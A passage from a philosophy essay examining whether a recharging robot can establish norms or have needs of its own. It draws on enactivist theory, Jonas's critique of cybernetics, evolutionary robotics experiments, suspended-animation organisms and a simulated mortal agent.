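In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) distinguish between establishing a norm and following one, a distinction they take from the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem. A system establishes a norm if its own organisation determines what counts as success or failure, and it follows a norm if its behaviour tends to meet that standard. In their view, robots, cars and coffee machines have so far only had norms that designers, users or observers gave them. They point out that the same object can be broken for one use and fine for another.

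To show how a norm could come from a system's own workings, they simulate a very simple cell. It contains a chemical A, which turns food F into more A but also decays. The amount of A changes at this rate:

d[A]/dt = −(k_b/6)[A]³ + (k_f/2)[F][A]² − k_d[A]

The brackets stand for concentrations. The middle term is the production of A from food, the first is the same reaction in reverse, and the last is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1.

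If the food concentration stays at 1.4, setting the rate of change of A to zero and dividing by [A] gives 0.075[A]² − 0.7[A] + 1 = 0. The solutions are about 1.76 and 7.57. A cell that starts with [A] above 1.76 settles at 7.57, while one that starts below 1.76 dwindles to nothing. With food below about 1.09, every cell dwindles, however much A it starts with.

The cell is in trouble below a level of 1.76. This threshold follows from the reaction rates and the food supply, and nobody entered it into the program. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore treat it as a norm that the cell's metabolism establishes.

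But a robot also has boundaries that nobody entered. The robot 900 metres from its dock needs 10 Wh to get home because of its power draw and speed, whatever the setpoint. So it can't be enough that a boundary follows from how a system works. The cell's boundary is different because it is where decay starts to outpace the process that makes the cell's own material. When the robot runs out of charge on the way home, it loses the ability to move, which matters to the argument only if moving is part of what the robot is in much the way that making its own material is part of what the cell is.

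The simulated cell also swims, tending to go straight while the food concentration rises and to turn in a random direction when the concentration falls, although its measurements are noisy. For each state in which the cell would die if conditions stayed the same, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would save it in time. They call the pattern of these required increases the normative field. The cell follows the norm when its swimming tends to change the food supply in the required direction, and goes against it when its swimming tends to do the opposite.

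Under this definition, following a norm is different from surviving. In one run, a cell twice moved the wrong way and still lived. In another, a cell made a slight detour, then swam towards the food but could not reach it in time. The robot that stops 90 metres short of its dock fails in much the same way.

Barandiaran and Egbert admit that their model cell follows its norm "blindly". It swims in response to the food outside it, and would swim the same way whether it contained plenty of A or hardly any. The recharging robot does better in this respect, because its own charge determines when it goes home. But an engineer supplied the charge threshold for returning, so on this view the robot did not establish the standard it follows. The cell does establish its own norm, because its boundary comes from its chemistry.

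### Inherited and taught goals

A mouse does not choose the blood sugar level that its body maintains. Its genes largely fix that level, and natural selection shaped those genes long before the mouse was born. If a system's norms are its own only when the system originated them, then the mouse's norms are no more its own than the robot's setpoint is.

Defenders of the control view can reply that an engineer has purposes and natural selection does not, so the robot's setpoint belongs to the engineer, while no one else can claim the mouse's. This reply works for wild mice but not for farm animals. Poultry breeders spent decades selecting meat chickens for fast growth, and the birds' appetites increased too. Farmers now ration the parent flocks, because birds that ate as much as they wanted would become too fat to stay healthy. People shaped that appetite for profit, yet it would be strange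 to conclude that a rationed hen's hunger belongs to the breeder.

The same difficulty arises with people, who act on many goals that parents and teachers gave them. The child in Basl and Sandler's example, whose parents predisposed her to want to be a musician, is an extreme case. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that a desire is fully a person's own when the person wants it to move them to act. His account may explain how an adult makes a taught goal their own, and it would exclude a robot that simply compares two numbers. But it would also exclude the mouse and the hen, which presumably have no desires about their desire to eat.

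These cases show only that a norm can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. They don't show that the robot's setpoint is its own, because the hen differs from the robot in many ways, including that it probably feels hungry.

Enactivists can accept this, because they mean something else by "source". On what Barandiaran and Egbert call the organisational approach, a system's norms depend on its present organisation, not its history. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the etiological account that Basl and Sandler use. They hold that selection favoured a trait because it was already doing something for a living system. On this approach, a flower that formed by chance would have the same norms as an ordinary flower, and a cell assembled in a laboratory would have the same norms as a natural cell if it worked the same way.

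This reply saves the requirement that a system be the source of its norms, but it weakens the external-specification argument. If history is irrelevant, the designer's choice of 15 per cent is no evidence about whether a low battery is a failure for the robot. Defenders of the control view have to show instead that nothing in the robot's present organisation makes it one, which may be true.

### Recharging that nobody specified

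The designer does not always supply the setpoint. Walter's tortoises, for example, had no stored threshold for returning to recharge. In later experiments, researchers used artificial evolution to produce the recharging behaviour.

Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada did this with a small wheeled robot in "Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot" (1996). The robot moved around a walled arena with a light in one corner, above a patch of floor painted black. A simple neural network controlled the wheels, and the experimenters evolved its connections by testing 100 networks in each generation, then copying and altering those that scored well. They scored each network at every step with this formula:

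Φ = V(1 − i)

V is the wheel speed and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A network therefore scored well by driving fast and keeping away from walls. The formula has no term for charge, the light or the black patch.

The wheels and the arena were real, but the battery was simulated. It ran down steadily over 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot reached the black patch. The network received the battery level as one of its inputs. Each test ended when the battery was empty or after 150 steps, so a robot that recharged could score up to three times as much as one that never did.

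After 240 generations, which took about ten days, the best robots drove around the arena, returned to the patch when the simulated battery was nearly empty, and then left again. They had no fixed threshold for turning back. The network had developed something like an internal map, and the robot's path depended on both its location and its remaining energy.

Nobody specified when this robot should recharge, or even that it should, so the second step of the argument is false here as a claim about the setpoint. The experiment shows that designers don't always fix the level at which a robot recharges. But it is a poor example of a robot with something physical to lose, because an empty battery ended the test only because the experimenters specified that it would.

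The Cyber Rodents, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described in 2005, came closer to having both. These wheeled robots were built in Japan for research on self-preservation and reproduction. They could search for battery packs on the floor and recharge from them. "Reproduction" meant two robots exchanging the parameters of their programs through infrared ports.

"Darwinian Embodied Evolution of the Learning Ability for Survival" (2011), by Stefan Elfwing and colleagues, describes robots that used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour during their lives to earn more reward. Evolution shaped the reward function. A robot had offspring only by mating, and its chance of mating depended on its energy level at the time, not on a central score that ranked the robots. The researchers ran the evolution in simulation and then tested the results on two physical robots.

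Here the designers wrote the rule connecting energy with reproduction, but not the final reward function or a formula for good behaviour. A critic could say that the rule is still indirectly the designers' norm. But natural selection also connects feeding with reproduction in animals, and that doesn't make an animal's hunger somebody else's. The more relevant difference may be that a programmer could reverse the rule so that simulated robots with empty batteries had the most offspring, and no robot would break down as a result.

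Neither experiment would change the enactive verdict. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that evolutionary methods spare engineers from deciding which features of the environment matter to a robot. They still conclude that current robots lack goals of their own, because these machines do not have to act to exist. If their verdict stays the same when no designer chooses the setpoint, the designer's role was not their real reason for it.

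### Machines that adjust or generate their own standards

Di Paolo tried a different approach in simulations he published in 2000, drawing on Ashby's idea that an unstable system can change its own settings until it becomes stable again. He evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot towards lights while keeping each neuron's activity within a target range. When a neuron's activity left that range, the connections to it began to change.

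Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. At first the robot moved away from the lights, and its neurons left their preferred ranges. The connections between the neurons then changed, and the robot eventually approached the lights again, although no robot had experienced this disruption during evolution. Di Paolo called this homeostatic adaptation.

The robot held a variable at a setpoint and also reorganised how it did so. But the experimenter had chosen the neurons' ranges, and selection had linked those ranges to approaching light. A network could in principle have settled into another behaviour that kept its neurons equally stable. Light also did nothing to keep the robot running. By enactive standards, the experiment is a useful model of how an organism adapts, but the norm has no basis in the robot's own continued existence. Di Paolo himself thought in 2003 that robotics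 had not yet produced machines that care about what they do, though he was optimistic that it had the elements for the next step.

Other researchers have looked for a drive that requires no particular goal. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one in 2005, which they called empowerment. It measures how much an agent's actions could affect what its sensors later detect:

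E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor state afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has only one possible outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce.

Suppose a robot on a large grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and its sensor reports its position. With enough charge for one move, it can end up on any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With enough for two moves, it can reach 13 squares, which gives about 3.7 bits. With a flat battery, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that looked far enough ahead and maximised empowerment would therefore tend to recharge, even if nobody had given it a charge setpoint or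 specified that charge was good.

A programmer still has to decide that the robot should maximise empowerment, so a strict defender of the external-specification argument will say that the norm has only become more abstract. In "Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?" (2016), Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge argued that empowerment could serve as an intrinsic value, but only if the agent's existence is precarious, so that losing control of its surroundings threatens the agent itself. Even if a robot maximises empowerment, charge is only a means to having more options, so its need for charge looks instrumental again.

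Habits are the most promising case from an enactive point of view. In "Modeling Habits as Self-Sustaining Patterns of Sensorimotor Behavior" (2014), Egbert and Barandiaran gave a simulated robot a controller that made it more likely to repeat what it had done in similar circumstances. Past behaviour lost its influence unless the robot repeated it. Under some conditions, the robot settled into patterns of movement that lasted because performing them reinforced them.

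A habit of this kind provides a standard that nobody wrote down, since some movements keep the pattern going and others let it fade. The habit can also conflict with what the body needs, as smoking does. So some enactivists think habits might give a machine norms of its own even without a metabolism. The objection that programmers wrote the reinforcement rule is another argument from history, and the hen example already counts against such arguments.

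A habit provides a standard only for its own continuation. A robot might settle into circling a lamp on the far side of the room from its dock, and anything that kept it circling would count as success until the battery ran out. Charge would matter only because circling requires it. Even running out of charge might not end the habit, since the stored pattern could survive in memory and resume when somebody recharged the robot.

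### A robot that flees its dock

Suppose someone reverses the charge sensor on the 60 Wh robot, so that it reports 60 minus the true charge. The rest of the program stays the same, including a rule to leave the dock when the reading passes 57 Wh. A technician places the robot on its dock with 2 Wh left. The sensor reports 58, and the robot drives away. Drawing 20 watts and moving at half a metre per second, it runs out of charge after six minutes and stops 180 metres from the dock, with an empty battery that the sensor reports as full.

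The reading stayed well above the setpoint throughout. As the robot left, the controller calculated an error of 9 − 58 = −49 and made no correction. If the setpoint were the only standard by which a low battery could count as a failure, the robot would have succeeded. The owner will call it broken, unless the owner reversed the sensor on purpose, perhaps to see how far the robot would get. In that case the robot hasn't failed by the owner's standard either, just as Barandiaran and Egbert's object is broken for one use and fine for another.

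For comparison, Bal Anand and John Brobeck reported in 1951 that rats stopped eating and starved, with food available, after the researchers destroyed a small region on both sides of the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite. Later researchers found that such damage also affects nerve fibres involved in starting movement, so the rats had lost more than their hunger. In 2005, Serge Luquet and colleagues made a more selective change by using a toxin to kill a particular group of appetite-promoting neurons in adult mice. These mice also stopped eating and starved.

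Starvation harms such a mouse even though the mechanism that should make it eat no longer registers the shortage. Restoring the mechanism would help the mouse because the mouse already needed food. The harm therefore can't consist in missing a setpoint, and step 4 of the external-specification argument fails as a general principle. The step could still be true of robots, but defenders of the control view would then have to explain why a robot has no standard beyond its setpoint, and the fact that an engineer chose the setpoint doesn't explain this.

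Barandiaran and Egbert's account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a norm consists in what would happen to the system under various conditions, and what would have to change for it to survive. On their view, a norm is not a mechanism inside the system and has no causal effect on it. A setpoint is a stored number that does have effects, so it cannot be a norm in their sense and can at most help a system follow one.

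The reversed sensor is also awkward for the minimal-need view, because the altered robot no longer regulates its own charge. If reversing the sensor removed the robot's need, the robot is unlike the mouse, which needs food whether or not it is hungry. If the need remained, something other than successful regulation must explain it. The obvious candidate is that the robot stops when its battery is flat, but that is equally true of an electric torch.

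## Whether running flat is a loss to the robot

A robot whose battery runs out stops, but like a torch, it works as before once someone recharges it. An animal that runs out of fuel dies, and food will not revive it. Jonas ended "A Critique of Cybernetics" with a version of this contrast, and enactivists still use it to explain why a flat battery is not a loss to a robot.

### Jonas's closing argument

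Jonas wrote that a feedback mechanism may be going or at rest, and that the machine exists in either state. An organism has to keep going, because "to be going is its very existence". Since that existence can end, he thought, the organism is concerned about it. He traced need both to the body's constant renewal of itself through metabolism and to an urge to carry on, and he concluded that only living things have needs. In steps, the argument is:

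1. A machine exists whether or not it is running.
2. An organism exists only as long as it keeps going.
3. A thing has needs only if it has to keep going in order to exist.
4. Therefore, organisms can have needs and machines cannot.

Steps 1 and 3 are enough to exclude the robot. The claim about organisms tests step 3. If an organism could also exist at rest, step 3 would imply that it has no needs. But animals plainly have needs, so we would have to reject step 3.

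The argument also doesn't show that everything that must keep going has needs. A candle flame exists only while it burns, but few people think it needs wax for its own sake. Jonas can exclude the flame because it has no urge to carry on. He thought we recognise this urge in other organisms because we are alive ourselves. This is little help with a robot, since someone who sees no urge in it may only be noticing how unlike us it is.

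### Organisms that stop and start again

Tardigrades are animals, mostly less than a millimetre long, and many live in moss. When the moss dries out, the tardigrade draws in its legs, shrinks to a barrel shape and loses nearly all its water. The usual estimate is that its metabolism falls below 0.01 per cent of the normal rate. In 2016, Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues described two tardigrades and an egg from Antarctic moss that had been in a freezer for 30 years. Both animals revived and the egg hatched. The hatchling and one of the adults later reproduced.

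Seeds can stay dormant much longer. In 2008, Sarah Sallon and colleagues reported growing a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old, found at the ancient fortress of Masada. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, which effectively stops the chemical reactions that living cells depend on. In July 2025, an Ohio couple had a son from an embryo frozen in 1994.

These organisms were at rest and later became active again, so step 2 is false as Jonas stated it. His defenders could reply in several ways.

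One possibility is that the organisms never quite stopped. This might be true of a dried tardigrade, but it is hard to believe of an embryo in liquid nitrogen. If such faint activity means an organism has not stopped, a robot with a flat main battery may not have stopped either, because a small separate cell often keeps its clock running.

A defender could instead say that the organism ceases to exist when it stops and exists again when it restarts, much as a meeting can end at lunch and resume in the afternoon. This is consistent, but it implies that until the rain comes, drying out is as final for the tardigrade as dying, even though drying out saves its life. It also removes the contrast with machines, because someone could equally say that the robot, as a working agent, ceases to exist when its battery is empty and exists again after recharging.

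A better reply revises the claim about organisms. Drying and freezing stop an organism's metabolism, but they also stop most of the processes that would break its tissues down. If a mouse's metabolism stops while its body is warm and wet, the tissues are soon beyond repair. A robot can sit on a shelf at room temperature without falling apart. On the revised claim, an organism differs from a robot because, in its ordinary conditions, its parts decay unless its own activity keeps renewing them. Enactivists call this precariousness.

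Precariousness explains the mouse, the dried tardigrade and the frozen embryo, but it does not easily explain brine shrimp. James Clegg reported in 1997 that brine shrimp embryos had survived four years without oxygen, at room temperature and with their cells full of water. He argued that their metabolism had stopped completely. Even in these warm, wet conditions, the embryos did not decay much faster than a robot on a shelf.

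A robot deteriorates at rest too, so a defender who points out that the embryos would have died eventually is left with only a difference in how long each lasts. A mouse's brain survives for minutes without oxygen, a robot with ordinary batteries may still work after a year or two on a shelf, and a date seed can last for centuries. If survival time at rest alone decided whether something could have needs, the robot would have a better claim than the seed because it deteriorates sooner.

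Jonas's defenders can avoid this result by relying on why the parts last or decay rather than on how long they last. A growing date palm replaces its own material, whereas the robot never made its motors and can't renew them. This difference is real and holds in all the examples of suspended life. But it is no longer the difference between something that can stop and something that can't, so the defenders need another reason to think it determines what has needs.

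### Needs that have nothing to do with dying

Step 3 ties every need to continued existence, but animals need many things that they can live without. In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel raised several kittens with one eye kept closed for the first two or three months of life. When they opened the eye, it was healthy, but the kitten could hardly see with it, because few neurons in the visual part of its brain still responded to that eye. The kitten had needed to see with both eyes while its brain was developing, and going without harmed it but did not kill it.

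Jonas's defenders could answer that such needs are secondary. On this view, a thing can have other needs, such as a need for light, only if it can perish through its own inactivity. The kitten meets this condition because it can starve, but that doesn't explain why being able to starve would make blindness bad for it. The more obvious explanation is that the blind kitten can't do or experience things it otherwise could.

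In "The Objectivist Ethics" (1961), the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand asked her readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She argued that such a robot could not have values, because nothing could be for it or against it. Her conclusion is plausible, but her robot is both impossible to destroy and impossible to affect. It seems clear that things can go badly for an animal that can never die but can still go blind or be in pain. Rand's robot may therefore have nothing at stake because nothing can affect it, rather than because it is immortal.

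Something can therefore probably have needs without being able to cease to exist. So the fact that the robot is still there after its battery runs out is not enough to support the control view, because the kitten was still there too. This does not show that the robot was harmed. We know what the kitten lost, but we have yet to find a comparable loss in the robot.

### What a flat battery takes away

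When the 60 Wh robot stops 90 metres short of its dock, its hardware is intact, but its program and the movement it controlled have stopped. Jonas compared the machine's hardware with the organism's activity, which makes the two look more different than they are, because a dead mouse's body also exists for a while after its activity has ended.

Someone could reply that the robot is its activity, so it ends when the program stops. But then switching it off would also end it, even with a full battery. Running flat would be bad for the robot only in the way that an ordinary shutdown is, and its need for charge would not be special. UBTECH designed Walker S2 to change its battery without shutting down, and on this view each change would keep the robot from ceasing to exist, as well as saving its owner time. Few people would describe it that way, presumably because the robot can continue where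 it left off after a shutdown.

Recharging sometimes can't restore what a robot lost by running flat. Suppose two copies of the 60 Wh robot have each spent a month learning the layout of a building. One stores its map in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The other stores its map only in dynamic memory, where each bit is an electric charge that leaks away, so the circuit has to rewrite every bit many times a second. Both run flat, and their owner recharges them. The robot with flash memory carries on as before, while the other has only its original program and must explore the building again.

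A robot that loses its map when it runs flat can do less than before. It is also more likely to run flat again, because it no longer has the route to its dock. So the loss affects the robot's own future as well as its owner's plans. But a laptop that crashes before someone saves a document also loses something it held, and we feel sorry only for the writer.

If the owner had copied the map to a server every night, they could restore it in a few minutes. The seriousness of the loss therefore depends partly on a file stored elsewhere, but that doesn't show that the loss isn't the robot's. An infection harms the patient, even though how badly it does so can depend on whether a pharmacy has the right antibiotic in stock.

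Whether running flat damages a battery depends partly on the type of cell and how long it goes uncharged. In an ordinary lithium-ion cell, copper foil supports the negative electrode. If the cell's voltage falls far below its normal range, the copper begins to dissolve and can later form metal bridges that short-circuit the cell. Many sodium-ion cells use aluminium foil instead and can tolerate being discharged to zero volts. A protection circuit normally disconnects a lithium-ion battery well before the copper dissolves, so a robot with either kind of cell will recover if someone recharges it the same afternoon. But the cells keep slowly losing charge, and if nobody finds the robot for two years, one with lithium-ion cells may never start again on that battery.

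These robots therefore have two viability limits: the charge at which the robot stops, and a lower charge at which its battery breaks. Only the robot with lithium-ion cells suffers lasting damage by crossing the lower limit, and a new battery repairs it, whereas no replacement part could revive a mouse that had starved to death.

An irreversible loss does seem worse than a reversible one, if there is someone or something to suffer it. But irreversibility can't show that there is. Burning a candle is irreversible, and it isn't bad for the candle. A reversible change can still be bad for the one who undergoes it, as when a dog goes hungry for a day, even if it is just as healthy the day after.

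### A simulated agent that can die for good

In many robot simulations, the "energy" value resets to full whenever the experimenters start a new run. Some researchers have built agents for which running out of energy is permanent. Chen and Chen (2026) compared resettable and non-resettable versions of the same agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*.

Their agent has a single internal quantity called health, which starts at 350 and can only go down. At zero, the agent's life ends. In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike style. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and offer the answer in exchange for protection, refuse but still appeal, or refuse in silence. Answering costs 1.75 units of basic damage, appealing without answering costs 0.25, and silence costs nothing. Ageing then adds four units, unless the partner protects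 the agent. The program multiplies each unit of damage by

f(h) = 2 − h/350

and by a small random factor. Here h is the agent's current health. At full health, a unit of damage costs about one point, and near death it costs almost two. An unprotected encounter therefore costs a healthy agent about four points and an agent at 175 about six.

The agent learns which reply persuades each partner. Some partners protect an agent that appeals after a polite request, while others respond better to an offer of exchange. The agent then chooses the reply it predicts will give it the longest life.

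After 60 encounters, Chen and Chen saved a copy of each agent and continued it in three versions. In the mortal version, damage accumulated and reaching zero health was permanent. In the reset version, the agent took damage during each encounter, but the program restored its health before the next one. In the third version, nothing affected the agent's health. They did this with 200 agents, then repeated it with another 200.

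Giving a partner the right kind of answer rather than the wrong kind raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in all three versions. In the reset version, it also added about 0.3 encounters to the agent's expected life immediately afterwards, but this difference had disappeared by the next encounter. The difference carried over only in the mortal version. Over 40 further turns, mortal agents that used everything they had learned outlived those that ignored the style of the request and the identity of the partner, by about 1.3 turns in the first group (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 1.7) and 1.0 in the second (0.5 to 1.4). In the reset version, using the same knowledge raised the agents' scores but did not extend their lives.

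Most of this follows from the way the program works. If it restores an agent's health after every encounter, no difference in health can carry over to the next. Chen and Chen also found that an agent's health affected its choices slightly more in the mortal version, by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the mortal agents maximised their expected life, whereas the agents in the other two versions maximised a separate score that didn't depend on health. The experiment changed both the goal and the finality of death, so it can't show that finality alone made the agents pay attention to their health.

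The comparison still helps separate three kinds of outcome that a word like "damage" can cover: a change in a score, a momentary change in the agent, and a lasting change in what the agent can do. Chen and Chen emphasize lasting change, and they say that calling something damage or death does not by itself make a program an agent. Running flat causes a lasting change if it erases the robot's only map, but not if the map is stored in flash memory.

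An agent's death was final only because the experimenters' rules made it so. They had saved each agent, which let them continue it in three ways, and they could also have reloaded it after its death. Chen and Chen acknowledge that the simulation reproduces only the function of a final ending and doesn't expose the machinery running the agent to physical decay.

Being reloadable doesn't rule out having something at stake. If scientists could one day restore a starved mouse from a perfect record, starving would still be bad for the mouse before they restored it. But we already have good reason to think that a mouse can be harmed, and experimenters don't give us such a reason for a program just by choosing not to reload it.

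### A robot wired to explode

Suppose an engineer fits the 60 Wh robot with explosives that go off when the battery is empty. Running flat would then destroy the hardware, the program and anything the robot has learned. The robot would have to stay charged to exist, which is more or less what Jonas required of something with needs.

Yet the bomb doesn't seem to give the robot a new need. If the engineer put the same device in a torch, the torch would also have to stay charged to exist, and nobody would conclude that something was now at stake for the torch. The bomb's link to low charge is also arbitrary. The engineer could rewire the bomb to go off when the battery was full, and then the robot would supposedly need to stay away from its dock.

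The result is different when something already has a good of its own. If a kidnapper straps a bomb to a hostage and sets it to explode when the hostage stops walking, the hostage urgently needs to keep walking because he already had a life to lose. For the robot to have such a need, the bomb would have to give it something to lose as well as a way of losing it.

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what could make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful for the robot, and looks for the answer in the continuity between life and mind. On his account, the danger from a failure of regulation must come from the decay of the processes that the regulation sustains. Destruction by some other means isn't enough. An animal gets from food the energy and material to rebuild the tissues that it uses to find food, and if it stops eating, those tissues break down on their own.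 If a robot is instead fitted with explosives that go off when its battery runs flat, the explosives are a separate device, and recharging protects the robot's metal and plastic only by preventing the explosion.

This explains why the bomb seems irrelevant, but it can't be a condition on every need. The hostage needs to walk even though his legs wouldn't decay if he stood still. Similarly, some *E. coli* carry a small ring of DNA with genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the ring, the antidote runs out first and the poison kills the cell or stops it from dividing. The cell would be better off with neither, but while the poison is present it needs the antidote as much as it needs sugar, if bacteria have needs at all. Di Paolo's condition is more plausible as an account of which things can have needs.

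The wording still matters. Suppose the engineer replaces the explosives with a spring-loaded hammer above the robot's processor, held back by an electromagnet. Recharging sustains the current in the magnet, and when the battery runs out, the current dies away and the hammer smashes the processor. There is even a loop, because the magnet protects the processor, the processor steers the robot to its dock, and the dock powers the magnet. The danger now comes from the decay of something that the regulation sustains, but the device is still only a bomb of a different design.

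Di Paolo could answer that the processor isn't decaying. If someone removed the hammer, the processor would be safe without power, but removing a part from a mouse wouldn't let it safely stop eating. The requirement would then be that the system's own parts or processes run down when they lose one another's support, with no extra device attacking them.

A much simpler system appears to meet this requirement. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with a glider from the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live only if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that rebuilds itself one square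 along the diagonal every four steps.

Each of the glider's five squares would die at the next step on its own, so each depends on the others. The whole pattern is fragile too. When three of its squares form a row, removing the square farthest from that row turns the rest into a motionless pattern within three steps. No bomb is involved, and the glider's activity is all that keeps it going. Even so, it is hard to believe that removing the square was a loss *to the glider*. One could object that the computer does all the physical work and the glider uses no energy of its own, but that objection wouldn't apply to a robot with a real battery.

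The robot that keeps its map in dynamic memory is therefore a better test. Its map fades in well under a minute unless the memory circuit keeps rewriting it. Rewriting takes power, which comes from the dock, and the robot uses the map to find the dock. If any part of this loop stops for long enough, the rest fails too, even though nobody has added a mechanism to destroy the map. By Di Paolo's standard, the map and the activity it guides look precarious in a way the wired robot's hardware does not.

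An enactivist might object that the loop only preserves a pattern, in chips and motors that would last for years without it, while a living cell makes its own material. But enactivists can't assume that only making material counts. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace the enactive idea of autonomy to autopoiesis but stress that later work has extended the original theory and may have departed from it. Some enactivists already think that a habit, which is also a pattern, could give a robot norms of its own.

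If patterns count, the robot with dynamic memory might have something at stake while its twin with flash memory has nothing, and an engineer could remove the stake by fitting a different memory chip. If patterns don't count, the robot could have something at stake only if its physical parts depended on its activity, as they do in a robot imagined by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which falls apart when it loses power. The 60 Wh robot's parts don't, so on that stricter reading a flat battery is no more a loss to it than to the torch.

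## The case that regulating charge is already a simple need

Defenders of the minimal-need view argue that a robot can need charge in a way a torch doesn't, even though a flat battery stops both. Unlike a torch, the robot measures its remaining charge and breaks off its work to find more before it runs out. On their view, this activity gives the robot an end of its own, so its need for charge doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes.

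### Purpose as negative feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is the classic statement of the idea that a control loop can give a machine a purpose. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wrote it, and they were the cyberneticists Jonas attacked ten years later. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final state in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They argued that such behaviour requires negative feedback, because signals from the goal have to guide it at some point. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour that these signals keep correcting along the way. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because the snake moves too fast to adjust its aim.

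Their evidence that bodies and machines work alike included a medical case. Some patients with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, cannot bring a glass of water to their lips. The hand swings too far one way, then further the other way, until the water spills. A badly adjusted feedback machine fails in the same way.

By the 1943 definition, a robot that returns to its dock has a purpose, whatever it is made of. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out a difficulty with this definition in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, and its waiting has a purpose even though there is no mouse to send it signals. The recharging robot partly avoids this problem because its goal is a level of charge in its own battery, which it can measure even if the dock is gone.

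Having a goal is not the same as having a need, since a torpedo has a goal but destroys itself in pursuing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "True Believers" (1981) helps show what is missing. Dennett proposed that we predict a thing's behaviour by taking an "intentional stance" towards it, which means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. He thought that anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way really does have beliefs and desires. He allowed a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. He allowed a lectern none, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

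Dennett also noticed that little ties a thermostat's beliefs to temperature. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Similarly, an engineer could connect the 60 Wh robot's charge controller to the battery gauge of a second robot, so that it sent the second robot to the dock while the first robot's battery ran down. The controller would do the same calculation, but it would no longer keep its own robot charged. So a control loop alone can't give the robot a need for charge, and the minimal-need view also requires that the robot run on the charge it regulates.

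### Work, fuel and risk

David McFarland, an Oxford specialist in animal behaviour, studied what such a robot would have to do to keep running. In *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993), he and Thomas Bösser called a robot self-sufficient if it can avoid a shortage of any vital resource that it cannot make up. In later work with Emmet Spier, he described the robot's life as a repeating cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Time spent on one activity is lost to the others, and a robot that works too long may run out of energy before it can refuel.

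The 60 Wh robot can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose it works 300 metres from its dock, leaves the dock with 57 Wh and otherwise has the power draw, speed and charger described earlier. Its owner is choosing among three thresholds for turning home:

| Threshold | Share of time spent working | Charge on reaching the dock | How long it can wait if the dock is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Wh | 58% | 5.7 Wh | 17 minutes |
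| 20 Wh | 56% | 16.7 Wh | 50 minutes |
| 40 Wh | 45% | 36.7 Wh | 110 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 9 to 20 Wh triples the time the robot can wait and only slightly reduces the work it does. Raising it to 40 Wh reduces the work much more. The best threshold depends on how often other robots occupy the dock, what the work is worth and how bad it is for the robot to be stranded.

An animal makes similar trade-offs when it decides whether to keep feeding where a hawk might see it. McFarland compared the robot's customers to natural selection, because people will stop buying a model that spends all its time on the dock or keeps getting stranded. This makes the robot's situation look more like an animal's than a single recharging threshold would. But it also gives defenders of the control view an argument, because the customer decides what an hour of work is worth and may count a stranded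 robot only as the cost of fetching it. McFarland treated a robot's ability to supply its own energy as separate from its having motives or a mind.

### The argument from simple organisms

Defenders of the minimal-need view can do without customers if they start from a bacterium. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the gut, swims in fairly straight runs broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. In 1997, Anuradha Rebbapragada and colleagues reported that a protein called Aer helps the cell detect changes in its own energy metabolism. When conditions get worse for that metabolism, the cell tumbles sooner, so it tends to end up where its metabolism runs better. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell responded only to the food around it, but *E. coli* also responds to its internal state, as the recharging robot does. The argument is:

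1. A bacterium that regulates its energy supply has a minimal need for energy.
2. It has this need because it depends on its energy supply and acts to maintain it.
3. A recharging robot also depends on its energy supply and acts to maintain it.
4. It makes no difference to a need what a system is made of, or who or what made it.
5. Therefore, a recharging robot has a minimal need for energy.

Feinberg would reject the argument by denying that bacteria have needs. Perhaps a bacterium needs energy only as a fire needs oxygen. Defenders can answer that a shortage of energy makes the bacterium do something that tends to end the shortage. A fire does draw in fresh air, because hot gas rises, but it draws in less as it weakens. This answer won't persuade anyone who thinks only beings with feelings have needs. The argument is for people who already think an antibiotic harms bacteria and want to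 know why a flat battery doesn't harm a robot.

The claim that the bacterium has its need *because* it regulates its energy is harder to defend. Like the mice with no appetite, a mutant without Aer or any other way of sensing its energy would still starve, so regulation seems irrelevant to the need.

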